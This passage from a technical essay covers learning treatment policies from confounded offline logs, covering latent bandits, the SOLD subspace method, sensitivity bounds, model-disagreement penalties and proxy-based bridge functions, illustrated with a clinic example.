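| Contexts depend on θ | The rule for contexts is undefined when β is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | Weak responders are always in the early stage, strong responders in the late stage |
| π_b depends on θ | Single records match, but linked trajectories do not | Doctors change only drug A for weak responders and only drug B for strong ones |

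The repaired example also separates this problem from the one in the previous section. In the 2024 example, ordinary confounding bias makes the average recorded reward 1 for every action, although giving any one action to everyone would earn 0 on average. In the repaired example, the doctors still act on a hidden parameter, but they respond only to the size of c, and the recorded average for each action is 0, which is the true average. The director would get the right value for every fixed guideline but still be unable to learn the subspace.

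### How much the ambiguity costs

In a remark on the lemma, Kausik and colleagues write that an action that gives the maximum reward in one bandit gives a reward of 0 in the other, because the subspaces are orthogonal. This is not true of the actions in their examples. When the drug has helped a patient early, a double dose in the late stage earns 2 in the same-sign bandit and −2 in the opposite-sign bandit.

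With the four changes to drugs A and B, the ambiguity does no harm. A patient with c = 1 gains 1 from the right change to either drug, so a doctor who has found the right change to A can keep making it and does not need to know how the patient would respond to B.

The remark is correct for actions whose features align with one of the subspaces. Suppose the clinic now lets doctors change both drugs at once. Raising both has features (1, 1), and raising A while lowering B has features (1, −1). For a patient known to have c = 1, raising both earns 2 in the same-sign bandit, the most any available action can earn, and 0 in the opposite-sign bandit. Raising A while lowering B earns 0 in the first and 2 in the second. A doctor who picks the wrong combination earns 2 points less per visit than one who picks the right one.

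But if the doctors had assigned combinations at random, the log would have identified the bandit. Raising both drugs would have helped some patients and harmed others in the same-sign bandit, and would have had no effect on anyone in the opposite-sign bandit. The same argument applies to any aligned action when neither the contexts nor the treatments depend on θ. So in the example with dependent contexts, the loss described in the remark can come only from an action missing from the log. The lemma's guarantee of a probability of at least 1/4 does not cover such an action.

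As before, a linear model can fill in the averages for missing actions, because the average effect of raising both drugs is the sum of the two separate average effects. For an individual patient, the doctor has to add that patient's own two responses. She can measure both by trying each drug separately, but then the log doesn't help her.

### Which assumptions the lemma forces

The lemma shows that the subspace can be impossible to identify if π_b uses θ, or if contexts depend on θ or on each other, even when every context-action pair has positive probability. Kausik and colleagues conclude from this that anyone who wants to estimate the subspace must assume that none of these dependencies exist. That conclusion is stronger than the lemma, which does not show that the subspace is unidentifiable in every log with such a dependency.

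For example, suppose every patient alternates between mild and severe episodes, so that each context determines the next. Each patient with two visits still has one reward from each kind of episode, so the director can estimate the average of β₁β₂ and tell the two bandits apart. Kausik and colleagues note that their estimation method can still find a good subspace in some logs that break the conditions.

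Relaxing the conditions matters for the clinic because independent contexts are unrealistic for patients. A patient's age, sex, medical history and stage of a slow illness hardly change from one visit to the next. Kausik and colleagues give randomised trials and A/B tests (randomised comparisons of, say, two versions of a website) as examples of data that satisfy their assumption. Randomising the treatment ensures that π_b does not depend on θ, but it does not affect which contexts a patient passes through, as in the example of the drug that may reverse its effect, where the doctors assigned every dose by coin toss.

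*Identifiable Latent Bandits*, by Balcıoğlu and colleagues, gives different conditions for a model in which rewards need not be linear in the hidden variables. They observe that earlier work on latent bandits gave no guidance on how to find the latent model. They use nonlinear independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering hidden variables from complicated mixtures of them, and prove that it can recover enough from historical records to infer the best action for a new patient. When the identification conditions held, their method clearly beat learners that used only old data or only new data in simulated and partly simulated tests.

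## Coverage within a trajectory and for every latent state

Some logs do show how patients differ. The simplest case is a clinic that follows each patient for a very long time while her latent parameter stays the same. If every context-action pair keeps turning up in her own records, the director can fit the linear model to that one patient. Write φ_t for the features at visit t and ε_t for the noise. Least squares then gives

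β̂ = β + (Σ_t φ_t φ_tᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_t φ_t ε_t.

The last term shrinks to zero as visits accumulate, as long as the features keep varying in every direction. The doctors may have known θ and acted on it, which changes which φ_t appear. But β is constant within one patient's records, so nothing in those records can be correlated with it. The director repeats the fit for every patient to learn the distribution of β, and therefore the subspace.

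This also solves the problem of the drug that looked harmful because severe cases received it most often. Suppose the illness comes in attacks, and severity is a lasting trait that the clerk's form still leaves out. At each attack, doctors give the drug to severe cases with probability 0.9 and to mild cases with probability 0.1. If the director pools all the attacks, she gets the same misleading recovery rates as before, 0.545 with the drug and 0.83 without it. But within each patient's own record, if it is long enough, the recovery rate is higher with the drug. If she averages these personal rates, counting each patient once, she gets the correct rates, 0.725 with the drug and 0.55 without it. The records need to be long because even after twenty attacks, 12 per cent of patients have had only one of the two options.

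The argument assumes a latent parameter that doesn't change and two kinds of coverage that positivity does not guarantee. The first, coverage given the latent, means that every context-action pair has positive probability for each value of the latent parameter, not only on average over its values. The second, within-trajectory coverage, means that the pairs whose rewards the director must compare appear in the same trajectory. All four logs below satisfy positivity, but each is consistent with two accounts that lead to different conclusions about treatment.

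| Log | Latent fixed? | Coverage given the latent? | Within-trajectory coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient stays in one stage of the illness, and the doses are random | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak responders are always in the early stage, strong responders in the late one | Yes | No | No |
| Doctors change only drug A for weak responders and only drug B for strong ones | Yes | No | No |
| A hidden condition changes at random at every visit | No | Yes | Yes |

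With a linear model, the director can use data with slightly less coverage, because the data must cover every feature direction but not every action. The doctors in the earlier example choose at random between the two changes that help a patient, one to drug A and one to drug B. They never make the two harmful changes, so coverage given the latent fails. But the director can still learn both entries of β from the two changes they do make.

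### Estimating the subspace from short trajectories

Most clinics see a patient a handful of times, which is far too few visits to estimate dozens of numbers. The method of Kausik and colleagues, called SOLD (Subspace estimation from Offline Latent bandit Data), finds the subspace without estimating any single patient's β well. It has five steps:

1. Split each patient's visits into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones.
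2. Estimate β from each half by ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty μ that pulls the estimate towards zero. This works even when a half has fewer visits than there are features. Call the two estimates β̂₁ and β̂₂.
3. Form the matrix ½(β̂₁β̂₂ᵀ + β̂₂β̂₁ᵀ) for each patient, and average these matrices over all N patients. Call the average M.
4. For each half, compute D = I − μ(μI + Σφφᵀ)⁻¹, where the sum runs over the visits in that half. Average over patients to get D̄₁ and D̄₂.
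5. Take the d_K eigenvectors of D̄₁⁻¹MD̄₂⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalues. They span the estimated subspace.

The target is the average of ββᵀ over patients. Each entry of this matrix is an average of a product such as β₁β₂. Every β lies in the subspace, so if the patients' β vectors vary in all of its directions, the matrix's eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the subspace.

The director splits the visits because noise in the odd ones is independent of noise in the even ones, so it averages out of the product of the two estimates. If the director multiplied one estimate by itself, the squared noise would remain, and would be larger in directions with little data. The top eigenvectors could then reflect where the log lacks data instead of how patients differ. Kausik and colleagues give this as the reason ordinary principal component analysis can return the wrong subspace.

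The matrices D̄₁ and D̄₂ correct for the directions that short trajectories miss. Averaged over the noise, the estimate from one half of a trajectory is Dβ rather than β, where D is close to 1 in directions with plenty of data and zero in directions that none of the visits cover. In those uncovered directions, the estimate is zero whatever the patient's true response.

In principle, two visits per patient are enough, one for each half, because the subspace depends only on averages of products of two responses.

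Step 5 relies on the identity

E[D₁ββᵀD₂] = E[D₁] · E[ββᵀ] · E[D₂],

which holds if D₁, D₂ and β are independent. This is why Kausik and colleagues assume that the behaviour policy ignores θ and that contexts are independent of θ and of each other. They also assume that two coverage constants are above zero:

- λ_A is the smallest eigenvalue of E[D], taken over both halves. It measures how well the logged contexts and actions cover the feature directions.
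- λ_θ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of θ, divided by R², where R is a bound on the rewards and on the length of β. It measures how much the patients themselves vary.

A trial that enrolled only people with nearly identical responses could have a good λ_A but a λ_θ close to zero. Researchers could learn a lot from it about the average patient but little about how patients differ.

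With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimated and true projection matrices is then at most of order

(1/(λ_θ λ_A³)) · √(d_K d_A ln(d_A/δ)/N).

Quadrupling the number of patients halves the error. Trajectory length affects the error through λ_A. Each half of a trajectory has H/2 visits, so D has at most H/2 nonzero eigenvalues, all below 1, and λ_A is at most H/(2d_A). With 50 features and 20 visits, λ_A is at most 0.2, so the factor 1/λ_A³ is at least 125.

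### What SOLD does with the ambiguous logs

We can run SOLD on the log that the same-sign and opposite-sign bandits share, in which each patient stays in one stage and gains or loses 1 per dose. Let κ be the average of s/(s + μ), where s is the sum of the squared doses in half a trajectory. For long trajectories, κ is just below 1.

Early-stage patients have data only in the first direction, and late-stage patients only in the second. Half the patients are in each stage, so the average of D is (κ/2)I, where I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. This makes λ_A equal to κ/2, or almost one half, and λ_θ is positive too. The matrix M converges to (κ²/2)I, because β₁² and β₂² are both 1 and no patient contributes anything to the average of β₁β₂. The corrected matrix is therefore

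(2/κ)² · (κ²/2)I = 2I

in both bandits. The true average of ββᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) in the same-sign bandit, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the opposite-sign one. Each of these has eigenvalues 2 and 0. In a multiple of the identity, every direction is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the direction SOLD returns from a finite log is pure chance.

The director would get a warning in this case, because Kausik and colleagues suggest choosing d_K by counting the large eigenvalues, and she would count two where she expected one. Their error bound also divides by the gap between eigenvalues, which shrinks as fast as the noise does. If she still uses d_K = 1, the bound stays above 5 with high probability however many patients she adds, which makes it uninformative because two projection matrices can't be more than 1 apart.

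The other ambiguous logs are more dangerous. Suppose weak responders are always in the early stage and strong responders, who react twice as much, are always in the late one. The same calculation gives a corrected matrix with 2 and 8 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With d_K = 1, SOLD returns the late-stage axis, which is at 45 degrees to both possible subspaces, but the computed error bound still shrinks towards zero as the log grows. The only sign of the error is the second eigenvalue, which is 2 instead of zero. The log in which doctors change one drug for weak responders and the other for strong ones gives the same matrix.

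SOLD succeeds on the earlier log of alternating mild and severe episodes, even though its contexts depend on each other. If half the patients start with each kind of episode, and the two kinds have the same features as the early and late stages, the corrected matrix has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) in the same-sign bandit, and (0, −2) and (−2, 0) in the opposite-sign one. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is (1, 1) in the first case and (1, −1) in the second, which is correct in both.

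No single patient has to go through every stage, either. In the illness with fifty stages, the director has to learn one pattern of signs. If the clinic follows some patients from stage 1 to stage 2, others from stage 2 to stage 3, and so on, these 49 kinds of record link all the stages. The director learns from them whether responses at neighbouring stages agree, and uses that to work out the rest of the pattern. SOLD's correction would be wrong for this log because it assumes that any two stages can occur together, but she could correct each pair of stages separately.

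### From the theorem to the experiments

For 50 features, a two-dimensional subspace, 5,000 logged trajectories and 200 decisions, the regret formula in the previous section gave 57, compared with 707 for LinUCB. That calculation left out the coverage constants. In the 2024 version of the theorem, the regret is at most of order

min( R d_A√T,  R d_K√T · (1 + (1/(λ_θλ_A³)) · √(d_A T/(d_K N))) ).

λ_θ can't exceed 1/d_K, which is one half here, and the simulation's trajectories have 20 visits, so λ_A is at most 0.2. The factor 1/(λ_θλ_A³) is then at least 250, and (taking R = 1 and ignoring other constants) the second expression comes to about 7,100. The minimum is the 707 of LinUCB. To get back to 57, the director would need about 300 million trajectories. The lower bound that Kausik and colleagues added in 2025 matches the rate in d_A, d_K, T and N, and the rate as they state it has no coverage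 constants in it.

The experiments went much better than this. Over 30 trials of the simulation, every version of the practical algorithm did at least as well as LinUCB, and the versions with tighter error bounds did better because they kept using the subspace for longer. However, Kausik and colleagues found the theorem's error bound too conservative, so they dropped one of its terms and scaled the rest by a multiplier that they varied. They say that such a multiplier must be tuned while the algorithm is running, which is awkward in a clinic. They did not test the algorithm with the stronger guarantee, because it has to solve a nonconvex optimisation problem at every step.

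The film recommendation test used only users and films with at least 200 ratings each, which left 1,589 users and 1,426 films. At each step the algorithm chose among 20 films of different genres. With one setting of the multiplier, it stopped using the subspace after about 70 recommendations but stayed ahead of LinUCB, so the log helped mainly by giving it a good start. The test does not show that real tastes lie in a small subspace, because the rewards came from a model built with 18 dimensions.

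### Hidden variables that affect the next state

In a latent bandit, the latent parameter affects only rewards. If a hidden variable also affects how the illness develops, the director's estimate can be wrong even when the doctors know nothing about that variable. For instance, in the earlier example from Kausik and colleagues, fitted Q-evaluation, which works backwards visit by visit, gave an estimate of order log H for a value proportional to H.

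A small example, simpler than theirs, shows how this can happen. Patients start out unwell. A drug works only after eight doses in a row, and a patient then stays well until she misses a dose. The recorded state includes whether she is well, but not how many doses she has had in a row. There are twenty visits, and each visit after which she is well earns 1 point. The doctors toss a coin at each visit to decide whether to give the drug, and the guideline is to give it every time.

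Under the guideline, a patient is well after visits 8 to 20, which is worth 13 points. In the log, unwell patients who receive the drug rarely become well, because very few of them have just had seven doses in a row. From the ninth visit on, one in 255 does. Fitted Q-evaluation applies this rate to a patient who takes the drug every time, as if the patient were drawn at random from the unwell patients before each dose, and so estimates the guideline's value at about 0.4 points.

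The information is in the log. About 2.7 per cent of patients happened to receive eight doses in a row at some point, and all of them got well. With linked records, the director can solve the problem by adding the number of consecutive doses to the state. She can't do this if past records don't determine the hidden variable, as with an unrecorded genetic condition.

If such a condition stays the same throughout treatment, she can try to sort the patients by it. Kausik and colleagues call it a global confounder, and they allow the doctors' decisions to depend on it. They group trajectories in which the illness seems to follow the same transition probabilities. The hidden variable is constant within a group, so it no longer confounds the evaluation there. They then evaluate the guideline within each group by a standard method and average the results, weighted by group size.

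Their guarantee covers guidelines and transition probabilities that don't change over time, and it requires three things:

- Separation. For any two values of the hidden variable, there must be some state-action pair that patients of both kinds visit often enough, and after which their next states have clearly different distributions.
- Mixing. Each patient's course must settle into a long-run pattern. The mixing time t_mix is roughly the number of visits this takes.
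- Coverage of the guideline. The log must include the states and actions that the guideline would produce. The evaluation happens group by group, so in practice each group needs its own coverage.

Given these, the method sorts all n trajectories correctly with high probability if they are longer than a constant times t_mix · log n. The logarithm appears because a single misleading patient record can prevent a perfect sorting, and a larger dataset is more likely to contain one. Kausik and colleagues also prove that a length of order t_mix is necessary, so more patients do not make up for short records here. SOLD works with short records because it does not need to identify each patient's type.

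Once the trajectories are long enough, the number of patients needed for an error below ε is the largest of several terms, which cover sorting the trajectories, estimating the groups' sizes and evaluating the guideline. The main term for evaluation is

H² τ_a τ_s S A · ln(U/δ)/ε².

U is the number of hidden values, and τ_a and τ_s are the largest ratios of the guideline's action and state probabilities to the log's. None of the terms contains 2^H. Finding the best guideline is harder than evaluating one. The guideline can't depend on the hidden variable, and choosing the best single guideline is NP-hard even when the mixture of patients is known. Kausik and colleagues therefore improve a guideline step by step and prove only that it approaches a point where small changes no longer help.

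They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Diabetes status influenced the simulated doctors' decisions, and the researchers removed it from the log. They also hid glucose levels during sorting because glucose reveals diabetes too easily. With 60 steps per patient, the method clearly beat fitted Q-evaluation that ignored the confounding. Accuracy depended on the sorting, and their own clustering method generally did better than a standard alternative, expectation-maximisation from a random start. The researchers knew that the simulator had one hidden trait and which trait it was, but a real clinic may not know how many groups to look for.

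Bandit researchers face a similar problem when they group users by estimated preferences. *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* (Liu, 2025) proposes two algorithms. One nearly matches the theoretical lower bound when there is enough data but can be biased when data is sparse. The other does better when each user has only a short history.

### Inferring the latent versus covering it

Coverage given the hidden variable fails if the treatments reveal that variable exactly. D'Amour raised this objection in 2019 to the idea of inferring the hidden variable from the treatments. The director might hope to use this shortcut because, if doctors give the drug mostly to severe cases, a patient who received it at eighteen of twenty visits is almost certainly severe.

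Suppose a patient's sequence of treatments always determines u, so that any given sequence occurs for only one value of u. To find the average outcome if everyone followed that sequence, the director needs the outcome for patients with each value of u, but the log has it for only one value.

Suppose each patient makes one visit, and severe and mild cases are equally common. Doctors give the drug to severe cases with probability 1 − q and to mild cases with probability q, where q is below one half. Guessing severity from the treatment is then wrong with probability q, which is also the probability of the rarer treatment within each group, so the director can't reduce the error without making that treatment rarer still.

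When each patient has many visits, whether the data are enough depends on whether the guideline's effect is determined by the whole sequence of treatments or by each visit separately. Take q = 0.1 and twenty visits. If she classifies patients by which option they received more often, she misclassifies fewer than one in 100,000. But a mild case receives the drug at all twenty visits with probability 10⁻²⁰, so if the outcome depends on the whole sequence, she will never learn how mild cases do on continuous treatment. If recovery at each visit depends only on severity and that visit's treatment, she can estimate the drug's effect on mild cases from the visits at which they receive it, on average two of the twenty. The objection is therefore decisive against methods that treat a whole course as one treatment, but much weaker when the latent state stays fixed and the model specifies how the effects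 of single visits combine.

She can also infer the latent state from something other than the treatments. SOLD uses rewards, and clustering uses how the illness develops. Neither method requires the doctors to treat different patients differently, so the doctors can choose treatments by coin toss, and coverage given the latent state can be perfect.

Balcıoğlu et al. use the contexts. In their model, each patient has a fixed hidden state Z, and the context at each visit is an unknown nonlinear function of a noisy version of Z. The function must be smooth and one-to-one, so no information about the noisy state is lost. Rewards depend on Z and the treatment. The general model allows nonlinear rewards, but the theorem showing that they can be identified assumes they are linear in Z.

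The method trains a neural network to predict which patient a context came from. Doing this well requires undoing the nonlinear function. Balcıoğlu et al. prove that, with unlimited data, the network's internal features equal the noisy hidden state up to an invertible linear map and a shift, if the dimension of Z is known and the patients are varied enough. The director averages these features over a patient's visits to estimate Z, then fits a regression of rewards on the estimate for each treatment. The unknown map doesn't change the ranking of treatments, because the regression adapts to it.

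Contexts depend on the latent state here, as in one of the situations in the lemma of Kausik and colleagues, but the results are compatible. In the repaired version of their example, where weak responders are always in the early stage and strong responders in the late one, the context reveals how strongly a patient responds but not whether the response is good or bad. A one-to-one function rules out this ambiguity. The doctors may also choose treatments based on the contexts, since the director can adjust for the Z she infers. She still needs every treatment to appear among patients whose hidden states are varied enough for the regression.

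For a new patient, the learner can estimate Z from contexts alone and choose the treatment that looks best. If the fitted model is accurate enough to separate the best treatment from the others, total regret stays below a constant however many visits there are. Otherwise, it can grow with every visit.

In simulations with 100 logged patients and 200 visits each, the method picked the best treatment 84 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a regression that ignored the hidden state. With a more complicated function, the method scored 80 per cent and the regression 52. A variational autoencoder, a common model for hidden variables that lacks this guarantee, scored 82 per cent with the simpler function and 48 with the more complicated one. The learned models did worse when there were more treatments or more noise in the hidden state, and with enough noise, an ordinary bandit that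 ignored the log did better in the long run.

The logged treatments in these experiments were all chosen uniformly at random, so the experiments don't test how well the method works when doctors choose the treatments. Two hundred visits is also more than most patients will ever make. Balcıoğlu et al. name the fixed hidden state and the one-to-one function as their main limitations. If two kinds of patient look the same on the clerk's form at every visit, no amount of training will let the method distinguish them by their contexts.

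## What can be learned when confounding remains

Suppose the clinic never recorded severity and its records are too short to sort patients by it. The director again knows only that 545 of 1,000 patients recovered with the drug and 830 of 1,000 without it. She does not know the true recovery rates, which are 0.725 if everyone took the drug and 0.55 if nobody did. She can still learn something if she assumes a limit on how strongly the doctors acted on severity, or if the form contains variables that reflect severity. It also helps if something unrelated to severity influenced the prescriptions, or if she can collect new data.

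### A limit on the doctors' hidden reasons

The sensitivity parameter Γ, a number of at least 1, limits how far the hidden variable u can shift the odds of a logged action:

1/Γ ≤ [π_b(a | x, u)/(1 − π_b(a | x, u))] / [π_b(a | x)/(1 − π_b(a | x))] ≤ Γ.

If Γ = 1, the doctors ignored u. At the clinic, the odds of receiving the drug are 1 to 1 overall, 9 to 1 for severe cases, and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so the smallest Γ for which the assumption holds is 9.

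To turn this into bounds on a value, write p for π_b(a | x), which the log reveals, and q for π_b(a | x, u), which it does not. Since 1/q = 1 + (1 − q)/q, and (1 − q)/q is between 1/Γ and Γ times (1 − p)/p, we have

1 + (1 − p)/(Γp) ≤ 1/q ≤ 1 + Γ(1 − p)/p.

Multiplying by p shows that p/q lies between α = p + (1 − p)/Γ and β = p + Γ(1 − p). This ratio corrects each patient's ordinary weight. If the director knew the ratio, she could average (p/q) · r over the patients who received a and get r̄(a) exactly.

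She does not know it, but she knows its range and that it averages 1 among those patients. The lowest possible value gives the patients with the worst outcomes a correction of β and everyone else α. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, use a closed form for this minimum:

α · m(a) + (1 − α) · (mean reward of the worst-off 1/(1 + Γ) of patients on a).

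With Γ = 2, α is 0.75 for the patients who went without the drug, and the worst-off third of them has a recovery rate of 0.49. The lower bound is 0.75 × 0.83 + 0.25 × 0.49 = 0.745. The upper bound uses the best-off third instead.

| Γ | Drug for everyone | Drug for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.41 to 0.66 | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.46 to 0.91 |
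| No limit | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.42 to 0.92 |

The last row gives Manski's bounds, which require no assumptions. At Γ = 2 the director would wrongly conclude that the drug does harm. The intervals start to overlap at about Γ = 2.7. At the correct value, Γ = 9, they contain both true rates but are hardly narrower than Manski's bounds.

By choosing a finite Γ, the director also assumes a specific level of coverage given the latent, because a finite Γ implies that q is at least p/β, which is 0.1 here. If the doctors had never given the drug to mild cases, no finite Γ would be valid. For the same Γ, rarer treatments have wider bounds, and a longer log does not narrow them. With Γ = 2, the correction lies between 0.75 and 1.5 for a treatment that half the patients receive, but between about 0.5 and 2 for one that a hundredth receive.

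### Bounds over many visits

Extending these bounds to repeated visits requires an assumption about how the hidden variable u changes from one visit to the next. In 2020, Kallus and Zhou bounded the value of a policy in processes without a fixed end, assuming that the hidden variables are memoryless. Namkoong and co-authors allowed confounding at only one visit, and showed that the bias from a persistent hidden variable can grow exponentially with the number of visits.

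Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow confounding at every visit, but assume that, given the recorded state, u does not depend on earlier visits. This might hold for a passing discomfort that the doctor noticed but did not write down, but it would not hold for a patient's income or lasting severity unless the recorded state contained good substitutes for them.

Their method is a cautious version of fitted Q-iteration, which works like fitted Q-evaluation but picks the best action at each visit. It first estimates how often the doctors chose each treatment. Then, for each visit, it estimates the cut-off below which the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes fall. It replaces each outcome with an adjusted one whose average is the lower bound above, and regresses the adjusted outcomes on the state. The adjustment includes a correction that ensures small errors in the cut-off have almost no effect on the estimated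 bound. In a simulation with 25 features and 5,000 records, the mean squared error of the estimated lower bound at Γ = 15 was 2.7 with the correction and 433 without it.

The guarantee requires uniform concentrability, which means the data must adequately cover all the policies under consideration, whereas ordinary pessimistic methods require coverage of only one good policy. The function class must also be nearly complete for the worst-case update, so that applying the update to any function in the class gives a result that the class can closely approximate.

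The assumption about memory is partly testable. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under positivity and a condition that rules out exact cancellations, u has no memory if and only if the recorded states and actions have the Markov property. The director can check whether earlier visits improve her predictions of the next state. If they do, she can add those visits to the state, but each one makes overlap worse, and the concentrability coefficient can grow exponentially with the number added. If the test rejects the Markov property and she is mainly worried about a permanent trait, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise recording more or using a different model.

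They also tested the method on a simulated illness whose hidden variable did persist, keeping its value from one visit to the next with probability 0.85. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration learned a policy with a value of −2.34. The cautious version reached −1.82 at Γ = 4, and −1.57 when the state also included the previous visit. The method therefore reduced the harm, but it still did much worse than always giving the moderate treatment, which avoided the harm and had a value of 0.

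Even for memoryless variables, the bounds get worse as the horizon grows. The two processes with identical logs in an earlier section showed that no method can avoid an error of order εH when Γ = 1 + ε. Kausik and colleagues also prove that the error is at most of order εH² for three methods: ordinary fitted Q-evaluation, its robust version, and a search for the worst transition model compatible with the log. For twenty visits, the two rates differ by a factor of twenty. Which rate better describes the actual error may depend on the illness. In a linear model with normal noise, Bruns-Smith and Zhou find that the loss from robustness is at most linear in the horizon if disturbances to a patient's state die out, quadratic if they persist at full strength, and exponential if they grow. This loss grows only with the logarithm of Γ in their model.

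If the illness behaves the same way at every visit, searching for a worst transition model has an advantage over robust fitted Q-evaluation, because the search can require the same worst case throughout, while fitted Q-evaluation may assume a different one at each visit. Kausik and colleagues compared the two methods on a grid of sixteen squares with eight steps and values of Γ from 1 to 50. The lower bound from the transition model was at least as tight from every square, and clearly tighter from some. They also subtracted a general allowance for confounding from the ordinary estimate, which gave a bound below −0.7 − 32ε, too low to fit on their graph.

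### Choosing Γ

The main objection to sensitivity bounds is that the director cannot learn Γ from the log, because a log of single visits is always consistent with Γ = 1.

A common way to choose Γ is to calibrate it on variables the clerk recorded. The director leaves one out, predicts the doctors' choices without it, and checks how much the predicted odds change when she adds it back. If smoking status changes them by a factor of up to 3, and she doubts that anything unrecorded mattered more than smoking, she can set Γ = 3. Or she can report the value of Γ at which her conclusion changes, about 2.7 at our clinic, and let doctors judge whether hidden reasons could have been that strong.

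Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied the first approach to intensive-care records of sepsis, with 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. Leaving out one variable at a time gave a Γ of 1.42 at the 90th percentile and 2.48 at the 99th. As they raised Γ to this range, the recommended policy moved from fluids alone towards vasopressors, a change that agrees with some clinical studies.

Calibrating Γ against the recorded variables works only if one of them is about as important as what the form omits. If the strongest recorded variable at our clinic had a Γ of 2, the director would set Γ = 2 and withdraw a helpful drug. I think it is more honest to report the break-even value, since it does not depend on which variables the clerk recorded.

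### Penalising disagreement between models

Another way to avoid choosing Γ is to build several models that each explain the whole log with a different hidden variable, and distrust actions on which the models disagree. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) call this disagreement delphic uncertainty in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*. They split the variance of an estimated value into randomness in outcomes, uncertainty from limited data, and variance between models that fit the log equally well. More data reduces only the uncertainty from limited data.

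Two possible explanations of the clinic's log imply different true rates. In one, severity does not matter and the recorded rates, 0.545 with the drug and 0.83 without it, are correct. In the other, the true rates are 0.725 with the drug and 0.55 without it. If the director gives the explanations equal weight, the variance between them is 0.0081 for the drug and 0.0196 for no drug. She scores each option by subtracting λ times its variance from its recorded rate. With λ = 30, the scores are about 0.30 for the drug and 0.24 for no drug, so she keeps the drug. With λ = 20, she withdraws it.

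Pace and colleagues train neural networks that infer a hidden variable u for each trajectory and use it to predict the doctors' actions and the value of those actions. The networks differ in architecture and in their prior assumptions about u. To evaluate a new policy, each network weights the records by π(a | s)/π_b(a | s, u), so every action must be possible for every value of u that the network infers. The method then uses the variance between networks as a penalty in Conservative Q-Learning, a standard pessimistic algorithm.

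In a sepsis simulator with diabetes status hidden, delphic uncertainty grew with the strength of confounding and did not shrink with more data. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect diabetes confounded. Pace and colleagues then used real records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, hiding some variables from the learner but keeping them available for evaluation.

| Variables removed | Conservative Q-Learning | Imitating the doctors | With the delphic penalty |
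|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 65.4 | 67.6 |
| Age | 64.4 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 59.6 | 61.8 | 65.7 |
| All fourteen | 59.3 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The penalty helped when confounding was strong and made little difference when it was weak. Six clinicians who compared treatments without knowing which method had chosen them also supported the method. But the evaluation could correct only for variables that the researchers had removed themselves, not for anything the hospital had never recorded.

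These experiments also suggest that a Γ of 2 or 3 can be too small. By the measure Pace and colleagues use, which is the largest ratio between the probabilities of an action for two values of the hidden variable, removing age alone gave 48. (This is not directly comparable with the odds ratio above, and a maximum over all states is more extreme than a percentile.)

Infinitely many explanations fit any log, so the penalty depends on which ones the networks find. If they all missed the explanation in which the drug helps, the director would see no disagreement and no reason for caution. Pace and colleagues reply that a limited set of models was enough to improve the learned policies. This is evidence that the penalty helps in practice, but unlike a correct Γ, the penalty doesn't guarantee that the true value lies within any bounds.

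### Variables that reflect the hidden cause

A proxy is a recorded variable that the hidden cause affects. Suppose the clinic's form has no box for severity but does include the results of two blood tests. Each is positive for 80 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones, although the director doesn't know these figures. Among the 1,000 patients on the drug, we would expect these results:

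| Test 1 | Patients | Positive on test 2 | Negative on test 2 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 740 | 580 | 160 | 379 |
| Negative | 260 | 160 | 100 | 166 |

The director looks for two numbers, h₊ for patients who are positive on test 2 and h₋ for those who are negative, that reproduce the recoveries in both rows:

580h₊ + 160h₋ = 379
160h₊ + 100h₋ = 166

The solution is h₊ = 0.35 and h₋ = 1.10. Half of all 2,000 patients are positive on test 2, so the average of h over everyone is 0.725, which is the true recovery rate if everyone took the drug.

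The function h, called a bridge function, need not be a probability, so one of its values can exceed 1. It works because its average is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.50 among severe cases and 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 1.10 = 0.95 among mild ones, which are the true recovery rates on the drug. Averaging h over all patients therefore weights each rate by that group's share of patients, even though nobody knows which patients are severe.

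Test 1 may influence which treatment the doctors choose, but it must not directly affect recovery or test 2. Test 2 may be directly linked to recovery, but among equally severe cases it must be unrelated to the treatment. A test repeated after treatment would not qualify as test 2, because the drug could change its result.

The equations have a unique solution only if their determinant is not zero. Here it is

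580 × 100 − 160 × 160 = 32,400 = 900 × 100 × 0.6 × 0.6.

The determinant's factors are the number of severe cases on the drug, the number of mild cases on the drug and, for each test, the difference in the rate of positive results between severe and mild cases. The determinant would therefore be zero if no mild patient received the drug or if either test were unrelated to severity. This makes the invertibility condition a coverage condition on the latent variable. The log must contain every kind of patient on the treatment, and the proxies must distinguish between them. With tests that were positive for 55 per cent of severe cases and 45 per cent of mild ones, the determinant would be only 900, and small sampling errors in the table would cause large errors in h.

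If severity had three levels, two tests with two possible results each would not be enough. The general requirement is completeness, which means that no nonzero function of the hidden variable averages to zero at every value of the proxy. Otherwise, two different effects of the hidden variable could produce the same records.

Bennett and Kallus (2019), in *Policy Evaluation with Latent Confounders via Optimal Balance*, assume that the distribution of the hidden variable given the proxies and the treatment is known. They prove that no single set of weights based on proxies and treatments can give an unbiased estimate for every possible relation between the hidden variable and the outcome. They therefore choose the weights that minimize the worst-case error over a class of outcome functions. If the true function is in the class, the estimate's error shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate.

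Bennett and Kallus require the average of 1/π_b(a | u)² over the hidden variable u to be finite for every action, which implies coverage given u. They call this condition weak overlap, but it is stronger than positivity given the recorded context. For the clinic's drug the average is about 51, and nearly all of it comes from mild cases.

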